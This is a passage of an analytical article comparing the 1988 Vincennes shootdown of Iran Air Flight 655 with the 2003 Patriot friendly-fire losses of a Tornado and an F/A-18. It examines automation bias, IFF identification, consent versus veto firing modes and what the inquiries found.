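# The USS Vincennes shootdown of 1988 and the Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003: two failures of human supervision over automated air defence

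## Supervisory control and the two air-defence systems

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. But the ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded the aircraft climbing steadily from take-off and answering radio queries with a type of code that airliners use. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains his findings and his superiors' comments.

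During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing its two crew members, and on 2 April they destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The military calls the mistaken killing of one's own or allied forces fratricide. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes on a radar's emissions) and the F/A-18 as a tactical ballistic missile, the short-range type that was Patriot's main target in that war. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting weapons to their operators, Hawley (2007) counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the campaign. Nine hit ballistic missiles and two hit these aircraft.

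Writers often pair the two cases as opposite mistakes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from a Georgetown University research centre, titles its account of Patriot "A Bias Towards the System" and its account of Aegis "A Bias Towards the Human". On its reading, the Navy arranged its staffing, doctrine and training around the sailor's judgement, while the Army arranged its own around the speed of the machine. The Vincennes crew then disregarded a system that was right, and the Patriot crews deferred to one that was wrong. Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity* makes the more general point that people can distrust automation and leave it unused, or trust it and no longer be inclined to question it. *Machine Failing* (2024) instead treats both shootdowns as accidents with roots in how the military buys and develops software.

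### Supervisory control, misuse and disuse

Both crews exercised supervisory control, in which a computer senses, tracks or acts, and a person monitors it, sets its limits and can intervene. The term goes back to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose early work was on remotely operated mechanical arms. In Sheridan's scheme, the person plans the task, instructs the computer, watches it run, steps in when something goes wrong and learns from the result. Between interventions, the computer runs the control loop by itself.

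Supervising an automated system is a different job from steering something by hand. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a course presentation at MIT, compared Patriot operators with air-traffic controllers and nuclear plant staff. Patriot operators have to keep a current picture of traffic they cannot steer, and wait for an event that demands a quick and exact response. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, described how crews gradually became supervisors as engineers added automation, without matching changes in training, procedures or staffing. A decade later, Hawley (2017) took a harder view in *Patriot Wars*, arguing that it is often unreasonable to expect reliable supervisory control of a complex automated system, because people are poor at sustaining vigilance and the broad awareness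 needed to intervene soundly. This is one specialist's retrospective judgement, though he had written similar warnings in 1992.

In a 1997 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley supplied the terms usually used for problems in how people work with automation. Misuse is relying too much on automation, while disuse is neglecting an automated aid that would have improved the decision, as when an operator switches off an alarm after too many false alerts. Hawley applied the term misuse to Patriot, and more specifically automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. He also adopted Parasuraman and Riley's criticism that designers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, and he placed this practice first in the chain of causes behind the 2003 shootdowns.

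The view that the two shootdowns were opposites depends on classifying each one by whether the machine's output was correct and whether the person accepted it.

| | Person follows the output | Person rejects or disregards the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output correct** | Sound reliance | Wrong override, a form of disuse. *Supposed place of the Vincennes, 1988* |
| **Output wrong** | Misuse; rubber-stamping, if the person made no check that could have shown the error. *Supposed place of the Patriot shootdowns, 2003* | Sound override |

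The grid applies only under certain conditions. A crew can wrongly override a machine only if the machine produced output relevant to the decision and the crew either had that output in view or chose not to look at it. A person can rubber-stamp a decision only if the procedure gave that person a chance to refuse it. Whether these conditions held depends on how each system handles a track, the computer's record of one detected object, which includes a number, position, course, speed, altitude and identity label.

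### Identification friend or foe

Both systems use a radio exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator on the ship or at the battery sends a query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. Aircrew and controllers call this reply a "squawk".

The exchange has several modes. The glossary to the Department of Defense inquiry lists Modes I, II and IV as military and Mode III as civilian, but military aircraft also use Mode III, and Fogarty called it the least reliable mode for that reason. Mode C reports the aircraft's altitude. Mode IV is encrypted, so a correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

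A missing reply is much weaker evidence, since the aircraft may be hostile, neutral, or friendly with a broken transponder, or the interrogator may be faulty. The other modes can also mislead. US forces in the Gulf had seen Iranian military aircraft squawk in Modes I, II and III and sometimes fly along commercial air routes, and the Iranian F-4 fighters that threatened US ships on 18 April 1988 had squawked nothing. A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, shows how hard it was to write rules for this problem. It warns sailors that the IFF equipment may be malfunctioning, but tells them to assume the aircraft is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives.

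### An engagement in Aegis

An Aegis engagement starts with the SPY-1 radar (SPY-1A on Vincennes), a phased-array radar that steers its beams electronically and can track many objects at once. It measures an object's position and movement, but it did not help the Vincennes crew identify what the object was. According to the Department of Defense inquiry, the ship's radar operators could not judge the size of a contact from any angle.

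Radar reports go to the command and decision computers, which open and number a track, update its position, course, speed and altitude, and attach any IFF reply they can match to it. A data link called Link 11 shares tracks with other ships.

When identification is manual, an operator next labels the track as friend, unknown or hostile, based on its location and speed, its IFF replies and any electronic emissions. On 3 July an operator labelled Flight 655 "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. Other crew members listen for the aircraft's own radar, which can reveal its type. The ship picked up nothing from the Airbus, but that did not rule out an F-14, which can fly with its radar off. Fogarty regarded visual identification as the only positive way to tell a friendly or commercial aircraft from a hostile one, but the crew had no fighter overhead to provide it.

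Operators do this work at consoles in the combat information center, the room where a warship displays its sensor data and its officers decide on engagements. When an operator selects, or "hooks", a track, a small text panel called the character readout lists its number, identity, grid coordinates, course, speed, altitude, IFF replies, tracking quality, bearing and range. To learn whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, the operator has to compare successive altitude readings.

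The captain and his senior officers faced four screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed tracks as symbols with lines for their velocity, over coastlines and air lanes. An operator could attach a label of up to 24 characters to any track, and a crew member had labelled the airliner's track "F-14". The screens could not show altitude in real time, so they lacked the measurement that would have contradicted the belief that an attacker was descending.

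IFF replies also reached operators by a second path, which bypassed the matching of replies to tracks. A device called the remote control indicator let an operator query anything inside a "range gate", a band of distance that the operator set by hand. The gate did not move with a hooked track. Unless the operator reset it, the indicator could show a reply from another aircraft near the track's original position, and the operator could attribute it to the hooked track. The command and decision computers held no such reply for that track. This is how the inquiry explained why the crew believed that the airliner had sent a Mode II code, which is a military one.

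The console operators then passed information to the captain mostly by voice, over headset circuits, through an anti-air warfare officer who sat beside him. The captain practised "command by negation", under which subordinates carry on unless their commander objects. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, observed in his endorsement of the inquiry that this made the captain more dependent on the anti-air warfare officer's advice. The practice made the captain something like a supervisor of his own staff, apart from his relation to any computer.

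Firing the two missiles that hit Flight 655, by contrast, was not automatic and took several deliberate acts. The crew broadcast warnings on the military and civil distress frequencies, and the captain obtained the task force commander's agreement. The missile system supervisor asked for spoken confirmation of the order to take the target and pressed a button marked "firing authorize". The captain turned a firing key.

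### An engagement in Patriot

Patriot is a land-based system. Its phased-array radar searches for targets, tracks them and helps guide the missiles, tasks that older air-defence units divided among several radars. The missiles are on separate launchers. The radar sends its data to computers in the battery's engagement control station.

Patriot's software classifies tracks, a step that Aegis in 1988 left to people. It compares a track's speed, altitude and path with stored profiles and sorts the object into a class, such as aircraft, cruise missile, anti-radiation missile or tactical ballistic missile. Classification establishes what the object is, while identification establishes whose it is, which for an aircraft depends on IFF and on where the track is flying. Missiles carry no transponder, so once the software has classed a track as a missile, the lack of a reply to an IFF query no longer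 looks like a fault.

The programs then work out which tracks are hostile and threatening and in what order to engage them. According to the US Army field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the system either engages the targets automatically or waits for an operator's command, depending on the mode, and the operator can override an automatic decision.

Two people in the station handle the engagement. The tactical control officer is responsible for identifying tracks and deciding whether to engage. The tactical control assistant helps with track information and fires the missile. A third soldier runs communications. The console map shows friendly tracks in green, unknown ones in amber and hostile ones in red. If a track stays unknown after an IFF query, the crew can call up its flight history or use outside sources such as airborne radar aircraft.

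The battalion controls its batteries from its own station, the information and coordination central, where an officer called the tactical director passes orders down to them. Patriot units operate under Air Force control, with an exception that mattered in March 2003. Hawley explains that a battery could fire in self-defence at what the system classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the classification also helped determine who had authority to shoot.

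By Bertuccelli's rough figures, detection takes about 20 seconds, the crew needs 10 to 60 seconds to verify the launch, the predicted impact point and the identity, and selecting a launcher and loading data into the missile takes another 20 seconds. That adds up to between 50 and 100 seconds, against a flight time of three to four minutes for an Iraqi Al Samoud missile. After launch, the interceptor flies towards a calculated meeting point, and the battery can send it corrections by radio. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* adds that the missile's own radar tracks the target on the final approach. The missile can therefore hit something other than the target it was launched at. Hawley believed that this happened to the F/A-18, when the seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the aircraft.

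### Consent mode and veto mode

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, or consent mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, or veto mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can abort the missile in flight in either mode. The human-factors literature also uses the terms "management by consent" and "management by exception" for the two modes.

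Aegis has comparable settings. Its automatic functions follow "doctrines", rules that the crew activates in advance. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems roughly as follows.

| Degree of automation | Aegis | Patriot | Part left to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Operator labels each track | Operator labels each track | Judge identity, then decide on firing |
| Automatic identification | IFF and identification doctrines query and label tracks; drop-track doctrine removes clutter | Automatic identification mode | Check the labels, then decide on firing |
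| Consent mode | "Auto SM" doctrine picks out threats and alerts the operator | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Act, or no missile leaves |
| Veto mode | "Auto-Special" doctrine | Automatic engagement mode | Act, or the missile leaves |

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, is therefore correct that both systems can, under defined conditions, engage targets without a person firing each shot. But this capability tells us little about how either system was used in a particular incident. The Vincennes crew fired manually, whereas Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves operators very little time to decide.

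Hawley regarded Patriot's automatic mode as close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement in progress. Commanders found a crude substitute for that control in the launchers, which can be set to "standby" or "ready". With its launchers at standby, a battery could stay in automatic mode without firing. But an order to make the launchers ready then became an order to shoot at whatever the system had already marked for engagement. The F/A-18 was lost after such an order.

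Published accounts disagree about which mode the Patriot batteries were in during the 2003 shootdowns. Bertuccelli, writing a year later, reported a belief that they had been in automatic mode, and Hawley says this of the battery that shot down the F/A-18. Kahn and colleagues state that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement. The disagreement matters for the four-cell grid. In consent mode, an operator who follows the machine has to act, and investigators can ask what the operator checked first. In veto mode, an operator follows the machine by doing nothing, so the record looks the same whether the operator considered the track and agreed or had not noticed it.

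### Measurements from Aegis, classifications from Patriot

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly in 1988, but they go too far in saying that it identified the aircraft as a civilian one climbing after take-off. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Department of Defense inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and that this remained "a matter for human judgment". Crowe was defending both the captain and the system, so his word alone might not settle the point, but the technical findings support him. The radar gave no indication of size, and the IFF code was in a mode that military aircraft also used. The identification doctrines in the table assign labels such as friend, unknown or hostile, which are not types of aircraft.

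Aegis's measurements were correct. They showed the altitude rising throughout the flight, and the only code that the computers matched to the track was Mode III, number 6760. Crowe and Fogarty disagreed about how much these data showed. Crowe held that the sensors gave no clear information that the aircraft was not an F-14. Fogarty thought that the captain might not have fired if the command and decision computers had been his only source of tactical information. On Fogarty's view, the system's output could be described as disregarded, but that output was evidence, and someone still had to draw the conclusion from it.

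Patriot's software gave crews a conclusion about what each target was, and it misclassified both the Tornado and the F/A-18. The system then proposed an engagement or carried one out, depending on its mode. To accept the result, an operator had only to press a button or, in automatic mode, leave the controls alone. Using the Aegis data took more work, because an officer on the Vincennes had to read the altitude on a console, notice that it was increasing, and work out what that implied about an aircraft that colleagues were already calling an F-14.

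## The inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns

The public record of the Patriot shootdowns is thin. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry investigated the loss of the Tornado. The US Army and US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters in charge of the war, investigated both shootdowns. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, then reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the campaign. The Army's board reports and the full Defense Science Board report are secret. Outsiders have a six-page British summary, short statements from CENTCOM and three pages of findings from the Defense Science Board. They also have the work of journalists and of John Hawley, who read papers from the boards of inquiry and interviewed people at the Army's air-defence base in Texas.

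### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at 02:48 local time on 23 March, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the board's findings. It was still 22 March by the clock the RAF used, so both dates appear in print. The aircraft had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet. Both crew members died instantly. The ministry's *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams killed* (2003) identifies Main as the pilot and Williams as the navigator.

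The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot units had no assigned role against aircraft in this campaign (Defense Science Board, 2005). A returning Tornado was therefore outside the battery's task until the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile and the right of self-defence applied.

The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight profile and other characteristics, including the absence of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the aircraft met them as it started its descent towards Ali Al Salem. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

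The crew's console showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. An IFF query brought no reply, and the crew launched. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis at MIT, gives an approximate timeline of the actions of the aircraft and the battery. In this timeline, the battery detected the Tornado when it re-entered Kuwaiti airspace, and the software classified it as a missile only after it had begun its descent. If that is right, the crew had been tracking the aircraft for some time but acted on a label that had only just appeared.

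The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. In his 2007 review, Hawley put the time at less than ten seconds. The board's figure is better sourced, because the board had the aircraft's accident data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. Hawley gave his in a passing remark about how little time crews have against ballistic missiles. But he had read the secret reports, and the two figures may cover different stretches of the engagement.

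The board also found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed the full training, but the training focused on generic threats and covered little about threats specific to Iraq or how to recognise false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Of the board's findings, this one bears most directly on the charge of rubber-stamping, because the crew needed no extra equipment to wait. But the board published no estimate of how long the reclassification would have taken, and a crew that waits for a real anti-radiation missile to change course may lose its radar and perhaps be killed.

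Identification failed on the aircraft as well as at the Patriot battery. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew. Ground staff had tested Mode IV before the engines started, and an RAF Regiment missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no problem, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. It ruled out the navigator having switched the set off, and thought a power failure the most likely explanation, since certain power failures might produce no cockpit warning. Procedures existed for aircraft with failed IFF, but a crew could use them only if they knew about the failure. The board also judged the written instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

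The battery's Mode IV interrogator was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode I, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. They could have done so only if the Tornado's fault had left its Mode I working, and a power failure might well have disabled both modes.

The missing codes may have been a result of the battery's isolation. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. They had no wide picture of the surrounding airspace, and the board thought a better one would have made them more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for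 its return, but the people who planned the return routes had not taken into account where the Patriot batteries stood or the likely arcs of their missiles.

CENTCOM gave a simpler account, attributing the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). It found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence, had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules as a contributory factor because they could not prevent the system from classifying a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew from engaging it. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, stressed that the shootdown had no single cause.

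If the transponder alone was the cause, a broken part in the aircraft led an otherwise sound weapon to misidentify it. If the criteria and rules were also at fault, the same accident could happen whenever a transponder failed on an aircraft whose flight path happened to meet the criteria. The British account, which also faults the criteria and rules, is more convincing, because transponders do fail and a system that treats the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile has to allow for that.

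### The F-16, 24 March 2003

In the next incident, a US Air Force F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery because he believed its radar had targeted his aircraft. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reformatted copy of a December 2004 news report, dates this two days after the Tornado shootdown, which is 24 March if counted from 22 March. That agrees with the Associated Press (2003), which reported a separate incident on that Monday and quoted an official who did not yet know whether an IFF failure was responsible.

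The battery did not fire in this incident, and the Defense Science Board attributed the error to the pilot, who had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile system. Some early reports nevertheless counted the incident as a Patriot error. When CENTCOM announced that a Patriot had probably hit the F/A-18, Fox News called that shootdown the third known time that a Patriot had failed to distinguish friendly from enemy targets. In their public summaries, neither the board nor the Army gave Patriot's classification of the F-16, the result of any IFF query or the time the pilot had to decide, so the incident cannot count as either misuse or disuse of Patriot's output. It does show that the lack of a shared picture affected pilots as well as missile crews.

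### The F/A-18C, 2 April 2003

Pilots already knew that Patriots were a danger to them. In his last e-mail home, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy described avoiding the batteries as one of his main concerns, according to UPI (2003). More than 1,000 aircraft flew over Iraq every day, and pilots followed "airborne highways" to avoid collisions. Just after midnight on 2 April, White and another F/A-18 pilot were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

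CENTCOM took more than 20 months to release its findings on what happened next, and then released only a summary. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that a Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command post, the information and coordination central. The command post designated the aircraft's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile, and its crew decided that the missile was aimed at them and the unit they were protecting. With each report the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", as CENTCOM put it. The second battery then launched two missiles.

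*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), the fullest account of what the crew saw, came out ten months earlier. Riggs drew on unnamed Army sources and on his time as a television reporter embedded with the battalion. His sources said that the screens in Echo Battery, which fired, showed a highly credible symbol for a ballistic missile, unlike any of the false tracks the soldiers had seen before. The symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking the object. The display gave a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's own position. Intelligence briefings had told the battalion to expect heavy attacks with chemical warheads in that area.

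Riggs is not reliable on every point. He wrote in one part of his article that the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile and in another that it had appeared as a ballistic missile, while the British board and the Defense Science Board both said it had appeared as an anti-radiation missile. On the F/A-18, however, CENTCOM's later summary supported his account that several stations gave matching reports and that the battery believed it was itself the target.

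It is still uncertain why the software produced a ballistic-missile track. The Washington Post noted that CENTCOM's summary gave no explanation. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the track was false and that investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. In Hawley's account, White's flight path never met the criteria for a ballistic missile, because the track did not belong to White's aircraft, but the interceptor hit that aircraft instead. The Defense Science Board, by contrast, said that in this case Patriot had classified a coalition aircraft as a ballistic missile.

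Riggs's reporting gives some support to both versions. Soldiers told him about "ghost" tracks that matched no real object and about friendly aircraft that appeared as missiles. His sources also said that after White's aircraft went down, the track of the other F/A-18 changed from unknown to ballistic missile. That would be an odd coincidence if the false tracks were unrelated to the aircraft. Interference might have both created false tracks and corrupted the tracking of real aircraft, but the released findings do not settle whether it did.

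These accounts do not settle the IFF question either. The press reports of CENTCOM's summary mention no IFF query to White's aircraft. Riggs's sources said the radars clearly showed friendly aircraft in the region, but that the other F/A-18 appeared as unknown. If the missile track was a false track separate from White's aircraft, a valid IFF reply from him might not have removed it.

### Whether anyone approved the shot

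Accounts of the launch conflict. Commanders had kept Patriot launchers at standby since the loss of the Tornado. According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley thought the director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. *Incident 445* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of accidents, instead says an operator fired after approval.

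| Account | What led to the launch | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | The command post ordered the launch of two missiles | Paraphrase of CENTCOM's summary |
| NBC News Clone | The command post ordered the battery "to launch status", and two missiles followed | Quotation from CENTCOM's summary |
| Riggs | An officer in the command post ordered the launchers up, which set off an automated launch | Unnamed Army sources |
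| Hawley | The tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, and the system fired in automatic mode | Board papers and interviews |
| AI Incident Database | An operator fired two missiles after approval | Press and think-tank articles |

On balance, the evidence favours Hawley and Riggs. The first two rows describe the same document, and the quoted words are better evidence than the paraphrase. An order to "launch status" concerns the condition of the launchers, so it is compatible with an automatic launch. The AI Incident Database is the weakest of these sources and wrongly assigns the Patriot battery to the US Navy.

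So probably nobody gave final approval for this shot, though the launch was not necessarily against everyone's wishes. According to CENTCOM's summary, as the NBC News Clone quotes it, the command post's staff believed they "had to quickly launch a countermissile". They were preparing to shoot, and may have expected one more decision before the missile left. CENTCOM also found that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated in the process", but did not explain which ones. It could have meant the director's order, the battery's response or a missing authorisation from above.

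Aborting the missiles in flight was the last chance to save the aircraft. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a general officer's reprimand for the tactical director because he had not terminated the engagement after launch. The board thought he had enough evidence to do so, but Hawley dismissed that judgement as hindsight. The timing supports Hawley. Navy officials told White's father that his son had seen the two launches and tried to evade, and that the missiles destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds. If that is right, the director would have had to recognise the mistake and send the abort within that time. A CENTCOM spokeswoman told The Washington Post that the military had decided against disciplinary action.

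### The Defense Science Board's review

The Defense Science Board's task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and published its summary in January 2005. It heard from the Army, the Air Force, CENTCOM, Patriot's manufacturer Raytheon and others, but warned that the fratricides involved complex chains of events and that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. One reason, which Riggs had already reported, was that none of the electronic data recorders in the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 was working. Soldiers had often complained that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce.

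The task force said Mode IV had "performed very poorly", which surprised nobody because the same weakness had shown up in many training exercises. Its members were puzzled that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly. They noted that coalition aircraft had made 41,000 flights in an area with about 60 Patriot units, so batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many sightings, even very rare failures lead to accidents. As a hypothetical example, if there were two million sightings and each carried a one-in-a-million chance of a mistaken engagement, the expected number of friendly aircraft lost would be two.

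The batteries were also poorly connected. Patriot, Aegis ships and airborne radar aircraft were supposed to share and match their tracks, but the task force found that the necessary links and software did not exist. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with its battalion headquarters as its closest contact, and in some cases that link was weak too. The Tornado battery was an extreme example. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a U.S. Army information paper, reports similar problems, listing a major shortfall in long-range communications, failures to receive early warning of missiles, and cooperation between Patriot battalions that units had worked out "on the fly".

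The paper also records that Patriot sites in the region did not share information about the anomalies they experienced. Riggs learned of an internal Army report about a battery in Jordan that had seen false missile tracks before the invasion. This information had not reached Patriot units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines. According to the internal report, sharing it could have minimised the problem.

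The task force's remaining criticism was that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Such a design would be necessary in an attack with many real missiles and very little time to respond. But in 30 days in Iraq in 2003, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The task force put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile, though these figures give a ratio nearer 4,600. It recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training to make this possible.

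### The nine correct engagements

Trusting the system also saved lives. Hawley counted 11 engagements by US units, nine of them against real ballistic missiles, and none of these missiles caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims nine successes out of nine. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. It judged the missile defence a substantial success, but acknowledged that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight.

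The crews in these nine cases worked with the same kind of display as the crew that shot at the F/A-18. In the first engagement, on 20 March, a Patriot destroyed a missile over Kuwait, and Army commanders credited it with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. A soldier in the control station told Riggs shortly afterwards that he had at first wondered whether the missile was real. If he had acted on that doubt and the battery had held its fire for long, an inquiry might have had to examine why the crew wrongly overrode the system. Nothing in the published record suggests that the nine successful crews made thorough checks that the others did not.

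In ten of the 11 engagements, a US crew or battery engaged a track labelled as a ballistic missile, and the label was correct nine times. In the other, the track was labelled as an anti-radiation missile but was the Tornado. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but the success against ballistic missiles is no evidence that Patriot could recognise an anti-radiation missile. Crews who had learned to trust "the system" therefore had no reason to trust the two classifications equally.

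The count of 11 also leaves out the missile tracks at which nobody fired. Riggs wrote that there had been hundreds of false ones, but gave no exact number. If there were 200, then nine of 209 missile labels would have been correct, or about 4 per cent, compared with the 82 per cent of engagements in which the target really was a missile. The 4 per cent figure is only an illustration, since nobody has published an audited count and some false tracks appeared in Kuwait before the war began. But if Riggs was even roughly right, either Patriot crews were refusing to act on the great majority of the missile symbols they saw, or the tracks disappeared before anyone had to decide.

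Riggs's reporting from Kuwait describes one such case from before the invasion. At the Camp Virginia headquarters, soldiers were watching what looked like an incoming ballistic missile when a Raytheon employee threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. The battalion's commander demanded that a company representative explain the false tracks. Raytheon's trainer on the site could not get the system to reproduce them, so crews could not practise telling false tracks from real ones.

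The soldiers whom Riggs met knew that Patriot was producing false missiles, but they lacked a quick and dependable way to tell which ones were false. This complicates the well-supported view that crews had complete faith in the system. Hawley quotes the secret Army reports as criticising "blind faith in technology" and training by "rote drills", and the British board and the Defense Science Board both found that crews learned to trust the system.

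### What independent evidence the crews had

The charge of rubber-stamping depends on whether the crews made any check that could have exposed the error. The battery that shot down the Tornado queried the aircraft by IFF, and the British board believed that a Mode IV reply would have prevented both its classification as a missile and the engagement. The board's summary does not specify whether an operator or the system sent the query. Either way, the lack of a reply gave the crew very little independent evidence, because the software had already used it as one of the criteria for classifying the track as a missile.

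The crew had little access to other evidence. The battery had no Mode I codes and no data link to its battalion. It could have called through the relay, but might not have received an answer within a minute. The crew could perhaps have checked the track's history, which should have shown that the object had been flying for some time before it began to descend. They could also have waited. The board's summary does not record whether they considered any of these options. On the available evidence, the crew accepted a wrong classification based on a check that could not have caught this error, which comes close to rubber-stamping. But the rules of engagement required no better check, and the training discouraged the delay that would probably have exposed the mistake.

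In the F/A-18 case, two batteries and a command post all reported a missile, which would have been strong confirmation if the reports had been independent. If two radars each had a one-in-a-hundred chance of showing a false missile at a given moment, and their errors were independent, both would show one at the same time only once in 10,000 moments. But if the same interference affected both radars, or if one station passed its track to the other, the second report would add almost nothing to the first. The operators were using the same type of equipment, running similar software in the same electromagnetic conditions. John Pike, of the research group GlobalSecurity, told Riggs that every radar had been reporting a separate track, and that the computers could become very confused as a result.

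Echo Battery's crew had a more direct test. A console tab labelled "track amplification data" would have shown whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. But according to Riggs's sources, the Patriots were leaving their launchers before anyone could check. The tab might not have helped anyway. If Hawley is right that interference produced the track, the screen would have shown the false track's speed, which may have looked fast enough for a missile.

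According to Riggs's unnamed sources, the crew of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles further south, received orders to launch at the second F/A-18 after its symbol had changed to that of a ballistic missile. Their officers waited to examine the flight data more closely, and the aircraft survived. No public official account confirms this. If it is true, the same battalion handled the same kind of false track in two different ways on the same night, and the main difference his sources gave was that Alpha Battery had more time.

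In the F/A-18 case, people in the command post accepted the machine's wrong classification and gave an order based on it. To that extent they deferred to the machine. But they had looked for confirmation and believed they had found it, and the launch probably followed from an order whose effect the officer had misunderstood. The usual reading, in which an operator is shown a target and wrongly approves it, therefore does not fit the case well.

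The battalion soon lost its trust in the system. On the day after the shootdown, Riggs's sources said, Echo Battery's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire on its own, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The sources thought that the 15 tracks were friendly aircraft.

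## Explanations in design, organisation and procurement

When some of Fogarty's findings leaked in 1988, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the Vincennes's sailors and not on Aegis. Several later studies examine earlier decisions by the people who designed the ship's displays, organised the defence of Kuwait and bought the software. Such decisions might explain why the two crews made opposite mistakes, or they might show that the mistakes were not really opposite.

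### Altitude on the Vincennes's displays

Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas at 10:17 local time, and the missiles hit it at 10:24. The ship's tapes, which recorded the data from Aegis, show it climbing throughout, but in the last two minutes people in the combat information center were telling the captain, Will Rogers III, that it was descending. Fogarty told a Senate hearing that his team could not reconcile these reports with the tapes. His medical advisers suggested stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that an operator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected.

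The displays made such an error hard to catch. The large screens did not show altitude, so Rogers depended on what operators told him over the headset circuit. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time on the gunboats.

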